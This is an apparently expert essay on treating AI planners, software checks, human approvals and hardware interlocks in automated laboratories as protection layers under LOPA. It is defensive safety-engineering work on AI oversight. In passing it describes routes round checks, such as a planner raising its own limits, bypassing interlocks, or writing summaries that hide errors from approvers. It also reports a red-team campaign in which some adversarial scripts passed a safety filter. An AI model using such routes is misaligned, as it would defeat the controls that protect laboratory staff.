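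A laboratory can detect some of the errors that two models share without having an expert check the answers. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite claims, of which exactly one must be true. For example, a laboratory could ask each model, separately, whether a plan keeps the vessel below 80 °C and whether it takes the vessel to 80 °C or above. If both models say yes to both questions, they have accepted the same false claim. This method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look the same as correct agreement. After a correction for the tested models' tendency to say yes, contradictions in their written answers exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both models had accepted.

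### When to use a fault tree or an event tree

Bridges and colleagues state that if the layers are not independent, an analyst cannot use LOPA and needs an event tree or a fault tree instead.

Some organisations break the independence rule to get a lower probability of failure on demand (PFD). For example, a shutdown function may have two sensors, one logic unit and two valves, where one working sensor and one working valve are enough to prevent the accident. Some analysts split it into two functions, each with one sensor and one valve, and multiply their PFDs. The result looks better, but it ignores the shared logic unit and any cause that disables both sensors or both valves. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it counted a planner and a reviewer as two layers when both act through the same power switch.

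A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Each shared part appears in the tree as a single failure. For the two checkers, one branch covers a shared cause and another covers two separate failures. Adding the branches gives the formula above.

An event tree starts from the initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether that safeguard works. The probability of each branch can depend on what happened earlier. For example, a laboratory might install a second checker to catch what the first misses, and that checker might fail 10 percent of the time overall. If 30 percent of failures are shared, it fails about 35 percent of the time when the first has already failed. If 60 percent are shared, it fails about 62 percent of the time in those cases.

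The laboratory can use either method and still apply LOPA to the rest of the scenario. For example, an analyst can use a fault tree to calculate one PFD for the pair, enter the pair as a single layer, and multiply its PFD by that of the relief valve, provided the valve is independent of both models.

### A proposal to certify three dependent layers

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a different way to deal with dependence. They argue that no single check can make a language-model agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Before execution, a user layer checks the plan against the person's intentions and the rules. An operational layer uses sensors to check whether conditions are suitable. A functional layer limits the machine's movements and forces while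 it runs.

Their example is a robot in a care home. In a laboratory, the user layer might check that the requester is allowed to use a solvent, the operational layer might check that the fume hood is running, and the functional layer might check that the heater stays within its limits.

Each layer's guarantee assumes that the previous one has held. The probability that the whole system is safe is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

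**P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both)**

This formula is exact and does not assume independence. If nobody has measured the conditional probabilities, the three separate probabilities still give a minimum for the probability that the system is safe. If each guarantee holds with probability 0.9, that minimum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2, or 0.7.

The proposal handles dependence correctly, but its layers are not three protection layers in a LOPA. In a LOPA, harm occurs only if every layer fails, whereas this design is safe only if all three guarantees hold. Bensalem and colleagues say that strengthening one layer cannot make up for a gap in another. For example, a perfect check of the fume hood would not catch a forbidden solvent. Common failures therefore have opposite effects in the two calculations, as this comparison shows for three layers that each fail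 with probability 0.1.

| Calculation | Failures independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer proposal: at least one guarantee fails | 0.271 | 0.1 |
| LOPA: all three layers fail | 0.001 | 0.1 |

If one language model runs all three layers, its errors will tend to coincide. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a calculation assuming independence is then too pessimistic, which is true for their design. But an analyst who applied that conclusion to a LOPA would underestimate the risk by up to a factor of 100.

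The probabilities are also missing. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that standard statistical methods do not fit, because each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it. For now, the proposal is most useful for deciding which check belongs at which stage. With measured probabilities, it could help estimate how often a dangerous plan gets through, which a LOPA would enter as an initiating frequency.

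### Protection from a different technology

To make the layers less likely to fail together, Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the functional layer on a model of the machine's physics that shares no parameters with the language model. They also suggest using different language models in different layers, but expect some correlation between failures to remain, since the leading models learn from much of the same data and all the layers process the same plan.

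Process-safety guidance has long favoured the first approach. *IS/IEC 61511-2* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2008), which reproduces an older edition of the international guidance, puts inherently safe design first wherever practicable. Where that is not enough, it recommends adding protective systems that use different technologies, such as mechanical, hydraulic and electronic ones. By that reasoning, a laboratory should first consider a smaller vessel or a weaker heater, then a relief valve or a simple cut-out, and only then a second language model.

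A mechanical cut-out shares no training data, prompt or password with the planner, but using a different technology does not remove every common cause of failure. Marszal points out that material that plugs a relief valve can also plug a safety system's sensors. A reaction that leaves solid deposits could coat the planner's thermometer and block the relief valve around the same time.

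## Can software checks between the model and the equipment count as a layer?

Most automated laboratories run ordinary software between the planner and the equipment, and much of it blocks commands that break a fixed rule. On RoboChem-Flex, for example, RoBridge rejects conditions the hardware cannot reach. Such software does not learn from text, so it avoids the errors that two language models tend to share. Nobody appears to have published a PFD for such a check, so the judgements about credit in this section are inferences from the LOPA rules.

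A check on commands protects only against bad commands. If the planner sends a correct command for 60 °C and the thermostat then sticks, the check has no bad command to block, so its PFD is 1 in that scenario. It can be credited as a layer only where a planner error starts the accident, for example when the planner sets the temperature too high.

### Fixed limits and locked drivers

The simplest check compares a requested value with a permitted range. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heater that accepts target temperatures from 4 to 150 °C. An engineer can test such a rule at both ends of the range in a few minutes. But the rule checks only the temperature, so a request for 140 °C passes whether the vessel holds a high-boiling oil or ethanol, which boils at 78 °C.

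*Safe-SDL* applies fixed limits to the state of the whole laboratory. It borrows a term from driverless cars, "operational design domain", for the conditions in which a system may operate. Engineers write each condition as a quantity that must not rise above zero, such as the measured temperature minus 150. Other conditions cover which chemicals may meet, where a robot arm may move and which steps must come first. A rule linking the temperature limit to the vessel's contents would stop the ethanol request, but only if someone had thought to write it and the inventory listed the right solvent.

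Limits offer little protection if the planner can change them. In PUDA, the system built by Ren and colleagues, the planner can use only the commands that a driver makes public. A heater's driver could make "set temperature" and "read temperature" public but keep the function that changes the maximum temperature private. A coding agent may rewrite a driver between experiments, but the new version must pass review and validation before the planner can use it. A laboratory that counts the driver's limits as a protection layer should treat every revision as a change to a safety device and have a person review it.

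Each PUDA command does one thing, such as moving to a position or dispensing a volume. This makes single commands easy to check, but permitted commands can still form a dangerous sequence. For example, ten 5 mL doses may each be within range but together overflow a 40 mL vessel.

PUDA has run real equipment for sample handling, materials synthesis and device measurements. Ren and colleagues report no safety test, and a simulator is still future work. They say PUDA cannot guarantee that every possible command is safe, and they leave that to range checks in the drivers, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human approval.

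### Limits for a single campaign

A researcher can set narrower limits for one series of experiments. Liu and colleagues did this on a liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry instrument, which separates the components of a sample and then measures the masses of their molecules. The software compared every request with the limits that the researcher had approved. (Whether that approval is itself a human layer is a separate question.)

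A request had to pass through several programs. The planner's service checked the emergency stop, the researcher's permission, the campaign limits and the method. A database service confirmed that the sample existed. On the instrument's computer, another service checked the method against an approved list and made sure the queue had room and nobody else was using the instrument.

Liu and colleagues tested these checks on the real instrument. The software refused or deferred 12 of the planner's 465 tool calls.

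| Reason for refusal | Requests |
|---|---|
| The planner repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the planner | 1 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

These refusals prevented confusion and wasted injections, but none prevented an injury. The planner never asked for an unapproved method or exceeded the injection limit, so the checks on those limits never triggered, and the trial provides no evidence about their PFD. Liu and colleagues describe the checks as operational rather than chemical because they control which actions reach the instrument and do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

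Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. It blocks new requests but lets an injection in progress finish, which is reasonable for this instrument. On a heater, the same design could leave the power on.

A check's independence depends partly on where it runs. Nine of the 12 refusals came from the planner's service and three from the service on the instrument's computer. The instrument's service is the better candidate for credit, since it could still block a bad request if a bug disabled the planner's checks. To earn it, the service would also need its own protected copy of the limits, because someone raised the injection limit in this campaign by editing the database directly.

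### Simulation before execution

A simulation can test a whole sequence of commands, so it could catch the ten doses that overflow the vessel. *PRISM* (2026) reports that most laboratories with a digital twin, a virtual copy of the equipment, use it for records and monitoring rather than to check plans in advance.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google that does check plans in advance. Its digital twin, VERID, tracks every container, lid, pipette tip and liquid volume on a pipetting robot. Before the robot runs a block of commands, VERID runs the block on a copy of the current state and rejects it if a step is impossible, such as drawing liquid from an empty well. VERID repeats the check just before the robot starts, in case something has changed.

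The team tested VERID on a real robot with food dye and water. In one experiment, the planner generated a move that would lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so VERID rejected the move. The planner then mixed the liquid with seven tips.

VERID did not predict some errors caused by how the liquids behaved. In one dilution series, each step should have carried half of the dye forward but carried about 68 to 70 percent, because the tips were working at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected. In another experiment, dye on the inside of used tips added 4.9 microlitres to a dose, making it about 41 percent larger than intended. Such errors only spoil the data when the liquid is food dye, but with a reactive chemical, a similar error could make a mixture much more concentrated than the simulation predicted.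 VERID also has rules against dangerous combinations of chemicals, but experiments with dye and water could not test them.

A simulation catches only the hazards in its model, so it matters who builds the model. In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), AI agents construct the digital twin from photographs and product documents. A "safety agent" then uses the twin to generate the guardrails that all physical commands pass through. This could save engineers a lot of work, but it weakens the case for crediting the guardrails as a protection layer. If an agent misreads the maximum pressure in a manual, the twin and the guardrails may contain the same wrong number. An engineer would have to review and lock the guardrails before a LOPA could treat them as a fixed check.

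### The Safe-SDL transaction sequence

*Safe-SDL* combines limits and simulation in a sequence modelled on database transactions. When a bank transfers money, its database either completes the whole transfer or cancels it, so that money never leaves one account without reaching the other. *Safe-SDL* calls its laboratory version CRUTD, after the first five of its six steps. For a planner that wants to heat a vessel from 60 to 80 °C, the sequence would run like this:

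1. Create: the planner submits the request, and the software records it with the planner's reasoning.
2. Read: the software reserves the heater, so that no other program can change it, and records the current sensor readings.
3. Undergo: a simulation runs the change, including the path from 60 to 80 °C.
4. Test: the software compares the simulated temperatures with the limits.
5. Do: the heater starts, and the software aborts the step if the readings move too far from the simulation.
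6. Confirm: the software checks that the vessel has reached 80 °C and releases the heater.

Simulating the path is useful because a vessel can overshoot on its way to a safe temperature. Reserving the heater stops two programs from giving it conflicting commands.

The comparison with a database fails once chemicals have mixed, because software cannot unmix them. Zhang and colleagues, whose framework builds on *Safe-SDL*, want laboratories to mark irreversible steps so that the software can require stricter approval for them or forbid automatic retries.

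The sequence is still mostly a proposal. *Safe-SDL* gives an illustrative case in which the sequence stops a dangerous catalyst addition, but leaves results from real deployments to a later version. In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues still call the safety gate "proposed". They have built basic software for controlling devices, but have not finished the hardware tests or safety statistics. They plan to introduce faults such as overheating and measure how many hazardous actions the gate stops. If those faults resembled real ones, the share of hazardous actions the gate missed would be close to a PFD.

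*Safe-SDL* describes its safeguards as multiple independent protection layers, but their independence in the LOPA sense is doubtful because the simulation, the limit test and the final filter on the heater's power may all rely on the same thermometer.

### The barrier calculation for a heater

The final filter in *Safe-SDL* uses a control barrier function, a rule that makes equipment slow down as it approaches a limit. A vessel far below its maximum temperature may heat quickly. Near the maximum it may heat only slowly, and at the maximum it may not heat at all. If the planner's request obeys the rule, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest setting that does. For temperature, the rule can take this form:

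**permitted heating rate = barrier rate × (limit − measured temperature)**

Suppose a vessel has a limit of 150 °C and is now at 140 °C in a room at 20 °C. Full power would heat it by 0.5 °C per second if it lost no heat. Its cooling time constant is 600 seconds, so it loses (140 − 20) / 600, or 0.2 °C, per second. The barrier rate is 0.01 per second.

The vessel may warm by 0.01 × (150 − 140), or 0.1 °C per second. The heater also has to replace the 0.2 °C per second that the vessel loses, so it may supply 0.3 °C per second in total, which is 60 percent of full power. The filter reduces a planner request for 100 percent to 60 percent and leaves a request for 40 percent unchanged.

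The filter repeats the calculation as the vessel warms. At 150 °C it would allow 43 percent of full power, just enough to hold the temperature steady. Without the filter, a heater at full power would take the vessel past its limit in about 34 seconds.

Now suppose the thermometer reads 20 °C too low. The filter applies the same rule to 120 °C.

| | Correct reading | Reading 20 °C too low |
|---|---|---|
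| Measured temperature | 140 °C | 120 °C |
| Permitted heating rate | 0.1 °C per second | 0.3 °C per second |
| Calculated heat loss | 0.2 °C per second | 0.167 °C per second |
| Allowed power | 60% | 93% |
| Temperature the vessel approaches | 150 °C | 167 °C |

The last row assumes that the planner keeps requesting full power. With the false reading, the vessel passes 150 °C after about 47 seconds and levels off near 167 °C, while the thermometer shows 147 °C. The filter lets the vessel overheat even though the rule is correct and the program has no bug.

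A second thermometer helps only if the filter combines the two readings safely. If one reads 140 °C and the other 120 °C, a filter that uses the average, 130 °C, would allow 77 percent power. Using the higher reading brings the power back to 60 percent. The laboratory could also shut off the heater whenever the readings differ by more than 5 °C. *Safe-SDL* recommends agreement between independent sensors before a safety-critical operation. The monitor that Zhang and colleagues propose reacts to missing, outdated or invalid readings, but a thermometer that always reads 20 °C low might still appear to be working.

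The filter also depends on how accurately its formula describes the vessel. If a reaction releases enough heat to warm the vessel by another 0.2 °C per second, and the formula omits this heat, the temperature can reach 170 °C even with a perfect thermometer. If the filter's computer crashes while the heater is at 60 percent, and the heater keeps that setting, the vessel passes 150 °C in less than two minutes. The heater should switch off when it stops receiving commands. *Safe-SDL* would run the filter on dedicated hardware with verified software, which makes a crash less likely but does not correct a false reading.

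### The University of Maryland test

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a software check much more extensively in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*. They let a planner based on Claude Opus 4.8 write programs for quantum physics experiments on trapped ions, which are charged atoms or molecules held in place by electric fields. Because the planner could write new control code instead of choosing from a list of commands, they put a safety filter between it and the equipment.

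The filter forwards a request only if the request carries an authorisation token, a digital permit valid for that exact request. To get a token automatically, a program must first pass a check of its code. The filter then runs the program in a simulation on a separate computer and compares every hardware operation with the limits the operator has set for each device. If a device has no limits on file, or the simulation gives no clear result, the filter blocks the program and refers it to a person.

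The filter uses no language model and checks only the limits on the hardware, not whether the experiment makes sense. The team gave the most hazardous equipment stricter protection. The filter rejects any program that would operate the oxygen supply, and the planner has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms for the trap.

The team then attacked its own filter at the University of Maryland, using the live control hardware but no trapped ions. It ran 1,932 scripts, including 631 realistic calibration scripts as a control group, and about 250 further tests of the filter's internal interfaces. The filter approved all 631 calibration scripts and rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, including those where values built up over repeated steps, which a check on single commands could miss.

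The filter did not block every adversarial script. According to QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, the campaign showed where the filter's protection ends, and the team used the results to plan improvements. Wang and colleagues designed the filter for a planner that makes mistakes and do not claim that it would withstand a determined attacker.

An analyst cannot convert these results directly into a PFD. The 631 approvals suggest that the filter would wrongly reject fewer than about 0.5 percent of similar calibration scripts, but a PFD measures how often the filter would fail to stop a dangerous one. The adversarial scripts do not reflect how often a planner makes each kind of error, so a laboratory would still have to estimate what share of its planner's dangerous programs would break a configured limit.

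### When a check earns credit

A software check can count as a protection layer if it is simple and tested, the model cannot change it, and any sensor it uses is not shared with the planner or another credited layer. Any check that depends on the state of the equipment needs such a sensor, but a check on requested settings may not need one, which protects it from false readings.

Simplicity matters because engineers can examine every rule in a small program and may even be able to prove mathematically that the program always follows its specification. *Safe-SDL* recommends such proofs for the most critical parts of the software, but notes that sensor drivers and communication usually rely on ordinary testing. A proof would not have prevented the false temperature reading in the heater example.

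A laboratory should test the check on its own equipment with commands that the check must refuse. For a heater, staff could replace the vessel with a harmless load. They could then request temperatures above the limit, feed in a false reading, disconnect the network and stop the program, and see whether the power goes off each time.

To lock the check, the laboratory has to deny the planner access to the check's code, limits and off switch. The same applies to any other model that might edit them without review.

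| Check | Evidence from real equipment | Suggested treatment in a LOPA |
|---|---|---|
| Range check in a locked driver | PUDA runs in several laboratories, with no safety test reported | One layer, if the laboratory tests it |
| Campaign limits | 465 tool calls on one instrument, none of them over a limit | One layer, if the limits address the hazard and pass tests |
| Simulation of the whole plan | VERID, with dye and water | No separate credit, but it may lower the initiating frequency |
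| *Safe-SDL* sequence and power filter | No safety statistics yet | No credit yet |
| Filter with limits for each device | 1,932 scripts on live control hardware | One layer, for errors that break a configured limit |

A laboratory gets no extra credit for installing several of these checks on one computer. Because the planner's error starts the scenario, the IEC 61511-1 rule on shared control systems allows credit for only one of them, with a factor of at most 10. A hard-wired trip that works without the planner's software could receive more credit.

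Even a factor of 10 can help the safeguards behind the check. In the earlier example, the planner wrote five plans per year that would overheat the vessel. If the check stops nine out of ten, 0.5 per year remain, and the over-temperature cut-out is in low demand instead of high demand. With a PFD of 0.1 for the cut-out and 0.01 for the relief valve, the frequency of a severe injury is

0.5 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per year

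This is still five times the tolerable frequency of 0.0001. To meet the target, the laboratory could install a more reliable cut-out with a PFD of 0.02, or choose a heater too weak to boil the solvent.

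## When does a human checkpoint count as a layer?

A person may notice a danger that software checks miss because nobody wrote a rule for it. In automated laboratories, people act as safeguards by answering alarms and by approving plans before the equipment runs them. Process-safety engineers have detailed rules for alarm responses, but applying those rules to plan approval is an inference.

### What LOPA requires of a person

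A person can act as a protection layer only if a clear signal reaches them in time. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) sets a "maximum allowable response time" for the whole response, from noticing the problem to completing the action. The action must also be physically possible. Some plant valves take several operators more than an hour to close.

The response needs a written procedure, training, documented tests and practice about once a year. If the procedure or the training omits the action, Bridges and Clark assume that the person will always fail. On the heated vessel, an instruction to switch off the heater at the wall when the high-temperature alarm sounds could earn credit once the technician has practised it, but an instruction to watch the temperature would not.

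| Situation | PFD of the human response |
|---|---|
| The response is not in the procedure, or nobody has trained for it | 1 |
| All conditions met, with at least 20 minutes to respond | 0.1 |
| More than 40 minutes to respond, a specialist analysis, and alarm and shut-off equipment built to SIL standards | 0.01 |

Some companies accept 10 or even 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from a control room. A PFD of 0.01 is outside ordinary LOPA, which normally assigns a person a PFD of 0.1 or higher.

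These rules are hard to meet in a laboratory that runs at night. The graduate students who answer the A-Lab's alerts from bed would count as a layer only if the alert reliably woke them, they had practised their response, and they could make the equipment safe remotely and in time.

### The data behind a PFD of 0.1

The usual value comes partly from an American handbook on human error in nuclear power plants. Its estimates assume a control room that always has several operators, who practice yearly and face no competing alarms. Many chemical plants have fewer people on duty, and a laboratory may have one or none. Bridges and Clark estimate that a person's PFD would be about 0.05 if every condition were ideal, and analysts round this up to 0.1.

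They also report 98 drills at three chemical plants, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. In each drill, someone, usually a shift supervisor, handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing one of 12 alarms and timed the response. The operators succeeded every time. Their average response time ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes depending on the alarm, and they had 10 to 30 minutes available.

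The formula for clean tests gives an upper bound of 0.03 on the PFD after 98 successes. Bridges and Clark suggest doubling the error rate because a real alarm causes more stress than a drill, which raises the bound to 0.06. This supports a PFD of 0.1, but only if the 12 responses are similar enough to count together. Several alarms had only five drills each, and five successes give an upper bound of 0.45. The card also told the operator about the alarm, so the drills did not test whether anyone would notice a real one.

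Analysts can also calculate a PFD from the conditions of the task. In one example, a tank of reactive liquid starts to overheat, and the control-room operator contacts a colleague in the field, who turns on a water spray. Bridges and Clark start from an error probability of 0.01 and multiply it by factors for stress, communication and feedback, among others, to get 0.047. If the operator can turn on the spray from the control room and watch it on video, the probability falls to 0.005. Most of the improvement comes from removing the conversation between two people. A laboratory could do the same by giving whoever receives the alert a direct way to cut the power.

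### One credit for each work group

Two people in the same work group do not count as two layers, because a group counts only once in a scenario. This rule also covers the initiating event, so if one member's mistake starts the accident, an analyst gives no credit to anyone else in the group. Bridges and Clark include supervisors in the group, because people who work together quickly come to trust each other and check less carefully. Maintenance and operations staff usually trust each other too much to count as separate groups.

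A second group can earn its own credit if it shares no staff with the first, it has a reason to find and report mistakes, and audits and near-miss reports show that it checks independently. Bridges and Clark normally allow the same person to count again only if the second action is far enough away in place or time, or if a repeated alarm gives another chance to respond.

In a small laboratory, the researcher who sets the goal, the supervisor who approves the plan and the technician who answers the alarm are probably one group. Suppose the planner writes five plans per year that would overheat the vessel. The supervisor misses one in ten, the technician fails to answer one alarm in ten, and the relief valve has a PFD of 0.01. Crediting both people gives

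5 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per year

The work-group rule allows only one of the two human credits, so the correct estimate is 0.005 per year, ten times the estimate with both credits. If the accident began with a wrong temperature limit in the researcher's own file, neither the supervisor nor the technician would earn credit.

Outsiders can find mistakes that a team has missed. A 2023 paper reported that the A-Lab had made dozens of new materials. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the paper was corrected after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The errors concerned scientific results, but a team could overlook a hazard in the same way.

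### Approving a plan from the planner's summary

An analyst can count plan approval either as a reduction in initiating event frequency or as a protection layer, but not both. In either case, the approver must be able to find errors that the planner missed.

A planner's summary is a poor basis for a human check. Suppose the planner takes a solvent's boiling point of 98 °C from a faulty file, but the solvent boils at 78 °C. Its summary describes the planned vessel temperature of 85 °C as safely below boiling. The summary is clear and consistent, so an approver who reads nothing else has no reason to object.

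The effect on the PFD can be large. Assume that the summary repeats or omits the planner's error in eight out of ten hazardous plans, and that the approver misses all of these and a tenth of the rest:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an approver who would catch nine out of ten errors with good information may catch fewer than two out of ten with a summary. The risk reduction factor is then only 1.2, so the approval should earn no credit as a protection layer.

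An independent approver needs three kinds of information that do not pass through the planner's interpretation.

| Information | Where it should come from | An error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw quantities, including totals | The exact commands that the equipment will receive | Ten doses of 5 mL for a 40 mL vessel |
| Hazard data | A safety data sheet that the approver opens directly | A wrong boiling point |
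| Equipment state | Labels, cameras and sensors that the approver checks directly | The wrong bottle, or a closed valve before the relief valve |

The third row matters because a correct plan can be dangerous on the wrong equipment. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, sample mix-ups and silent failures among the problems in biological experiments. An approver could not find any of these by reading the plan.

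An approval can also go out of date. Bridges and colleagues describe a welding permit issued when no flammable material was present at the site. Flammable material later reached the welding sparks. A laboratory approval should therefore apply only to the exact commands the person saw, expire after a set time, and require a new check of the equipment just before the start.

The chromatography campaign of Liu and colleagues shows how much an approval can depend on the planner. The researcher stated the requirements, the planner drafted limits from them, and the researcher approved the draft. This saves work, and a researcher can easily spot a wrong number. But if the planner leaves out a limit, nothing in the draft shows that it is missing. Comparing the draft with a list from the hazard analysis would solve this.

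The same team checked its scientific result more independently. The planner had identified the dye that the reaction produced, and three chemists reviewed its reasoning and agreed. The researchers also made a reference sample of the dye, which gave the same signals as the reaction product when measured. The measurement is the stronger check because it did not rely on the planner's argument. An approver could check a doubtful hazard similarly, for example by measuring how much heat a small sample gives off before allowing a larger batch.

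### Approval at high volume

A planner can produce plans faster than a person can read them carefully. In the earlier example, it wrote 20 plans per working day, and one in 1,000 was hazardous. An approver would see a hazardous plan about once every 50 working days. After ten weeks of harmless plans, it would be natural to start approving new ones at a glance.

Bridges and Clark estimate that a badly managed workload can multiply human error by up to 10, and fatigue by up to 20. A person with a PFD of 0.05 under ideal conditions would miss half the hazards under the worst workload, and fatigue alone could remove the protection entirely. These figures are upper limits from process plants, so they apply only roughly to an approver in a laboratory. Too little work is also a problem, because a bored person looks for distractions.

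A checklist can help. According to the nuclear handbook, people skip about one item in 1,000 when they tick off a list of up to ten items, and one in 20 when they have a written procedure but do not use it. If fatigue multiplied the first figure by 20, a tired approver using a checklist would skip one item in 50, still fewer than a rested approver who ignores the checklist. These figures do not include items that an approver reads but misjudges.

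The laboratory can measure approval quality by mixing hazardous test plans with the ordinary ones and preventing the equipment from running them. If the approver stops 29 out of 29 varied test plans, the result supports a PFD of 0.1. With the tests spread over a year, the approver would see a hazardous plan every seven or eight working days instead of every 50. This may keep the approver alert, in which case the measured PFD holds only while the tests continue.

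Another option is to ask for fewer approvals. Liu and colleagues used one approval for a whole campaign, in which the planner made 465 tool calls. The researcher could study the limits properly instead of confirming each injection. But one mistake in the approval affects the whole campaign, so this works best when separate software enforces the limits.

### The dispute over AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has brought human oversight into public debate. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026. A user describes an experiment in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents then searches the literature, chooses reagents, designs the procedure, writes the code and runs the instruments. The agents use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to VnExpress' *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm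 sinh học* (2026).

In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA wrote a sentence into 78 strands of DNA, read the strands and recovered the text exactly. 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that the run took about 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware steps. People mainly cleared waste and refilled reagents and supplies when the system prompted them. VnExpress adds that they replaced buffer solution and tubes and supplied 108 extra pipette tips.

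People did more than this over the whole project. They built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, helped after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). An earlier version of the project's paper, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), described the workflow as running "without human intervention". That is a fair description of how the agents coordinated their work, but not of the laboratory as a whole.

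The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questioned whether there was enough oversight in remarks to *Nature* that Turner quotes. He said that once people have set up the operation, "you're not in the loop" and cannot keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments.

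In a commentary on the work, James Zou of Stanford University distinguished operational safety from biosecurity. AutoDNA tests its code in a simulation, which caught an attempt to read a sample's fluorescence before the sample was in the instrument. Such a simulation can find faulty steps, but it does not test whether an experiment could be misused to cause biological harm. Zou wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments before they run.

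Under LOPA, Lucks is right that a person who starts an experiment and leaves is not a protection layer. The people who refilled AutoDNA's supplies would not count either, because their job was to keep the experiment running. But having someone approve every step would be a poor solution. The system carried out a step every 64 seconds on average, day and night. Approving all 11,382 steps at 15 seconds each would have taken 47 hours, and 15 seconds is hardly enough time to check quantities or hazards.

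Zou's screening and Chen's authorisation steps are better places for a human checkpoint, because the person can examine the whole experiment before it starts. The need for a checkpoint depends on the hazard. AutoDNA's demonstrations used tiny volumes of nucleic acids and no living cells or animals, so close supervision would have prevented little physical harm. Working without close supervision would be much harder to defend for dangerous microbes or reactive chemicals.

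### Five decisions to keep with people

A laboratory can safely let a model stop an experiment, tighten a limit or call for help, provided that stopping leaves the equipment in a safe state. Five other decisions should never depend on a model's judgment, because a mistake in any of them can remove a protection or expose someone to a hazard that the LOPA did not consider.

**Admitting a new class of hazard.** A laboratory's first pressurised vessel, explosive reagent or dangerous microbe has no initiating frequency and no assigned safeguards until someone analyses it. A model may know more chemistry than the person on duty, which is a good reason to let it raise concerns, but its knowledge does not show that the building has the right ventilation, relief valve or emergency plan. The approver should come from outside the research group, because the group has an interest in starting the experiment.

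**Raising a limit.** A limit gives no protection if the planner can raise it, so a person should approve any increase. One objection is that initial limits are often too cautious, and researchers will find a way around a slow process. In the campaign of Liu and colleagues, the researcher wanted a higher injection limit about 20 minutes after approving the first one, and the change bypassed the approval step. A laboratory should make amendments quick, but require the person approving them to see the old value, the new value and the hazard that the limit controls.

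Bypassing an interlock raises its PFD to 1 in every scenario that relies on it. The planner may recommend a bypass because a sensor seems faulty, but it could be wrong about which sensor has failed. False trips are a nuisance, and each one leads to another restart, but a person should still authorise a bypass only with a substitute protection in place and for a fixed period, because people forget to remove bypasses.

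**Restarting after a trip.** A trip means that something went wrong or a safety device is faulty, and restarting before anyone knows which may repeat the danger. Bridges and Clark cite evidence that about half of major accidents in chemical and related industries happen during startup. The best argument for letting a model restart the equipment is that people often make mistakes. At one site they made seven errors in 17 startups, four of which could have led to an accident. A model might follow the steps more reliably. It could guide or perform the procedure after a person has found the cause of the trip and decided to restart. That person should stay out of the danger zone. For the same reason, Bridges and colleagues recommend moving the operator's station away from the front of a furnace when lighting its burner.

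A mistake in allowing entry to a robot cell can injure someone directly. A planner may treat the arm as stopped because it sent a stop command, or treat the cell as empty because a camera cannot see someone behind a cabinet. People may need to enter often to refill supplies or clear waste, and a long approval each time would encourage shortcuts. The person entering can make the decision, using a physical control that keeps the robot stopped until they leave. The planner may request a refill, but it should have no way to release the robot while someone is inside.

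Reserving these decisions will cause delays, especially at night. If equipment trips at 2 a.m. and stays off until 8 a.m., the laboratory loses six hours, or about 3 percent of an experiment as long as AutoDNA's. Waking someone to approve a restart would save most of that time, but waiting is usually better because the person would be tired and unable to inspect the equipment. If the stopped experiment would become dangerous before morning, the laboratory needs an automatic way to make it safe or a trained person on site.

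The list also has to stay short. If a laboratory sends every small change in temperature or volume to the same person, that person will have less attention left for the five decisions that matter most. Routine changes can go through the software checks if they stay within limits that a person has set.

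## Which interlocks must work without the model?

A vessel may overheat at night, when no trained person is nearby and no model is running. An interlock can still cut the power if it has its own sensor, logic and switch. Every interlock costs money and needs testing, so a laboratory has to decide where it can rely on a model instead.

An interlock works without the model only if it acts both when the model is off and when the model is running but wrong. For example, a heater cut-out with its own thermometer still protects the vessel if the model's server crashes, but one wrong command can disable it if the model is able to raise the cut-out's limit.

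### Four conditions

A safeguard must not depend on the model if any of these conditions holds:

1. The model can cause the hazard.
2. Harm can arrive before the model responds.
3. The consequence is a serious injury or a death.
4. A simple device that staff can test would do the job.

No standard contains this list, which is an inference from LOPA and from official guidance. The first condition is LOPA's independence rule.

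For the second condition, the laboratory has to add up every delay:

**response time = time between readings + time to decide + time to act**

In the barrier example, a heater at full power took the vessel from 140 °C past its 150 °C limit in about 34 seconds. A model that receives a reading every 30 seconds, decides in 10 and operates a switch in 2 could take 42 seconds to respond. A simple controller that reads the thermometer every second would need about 3 seconds.

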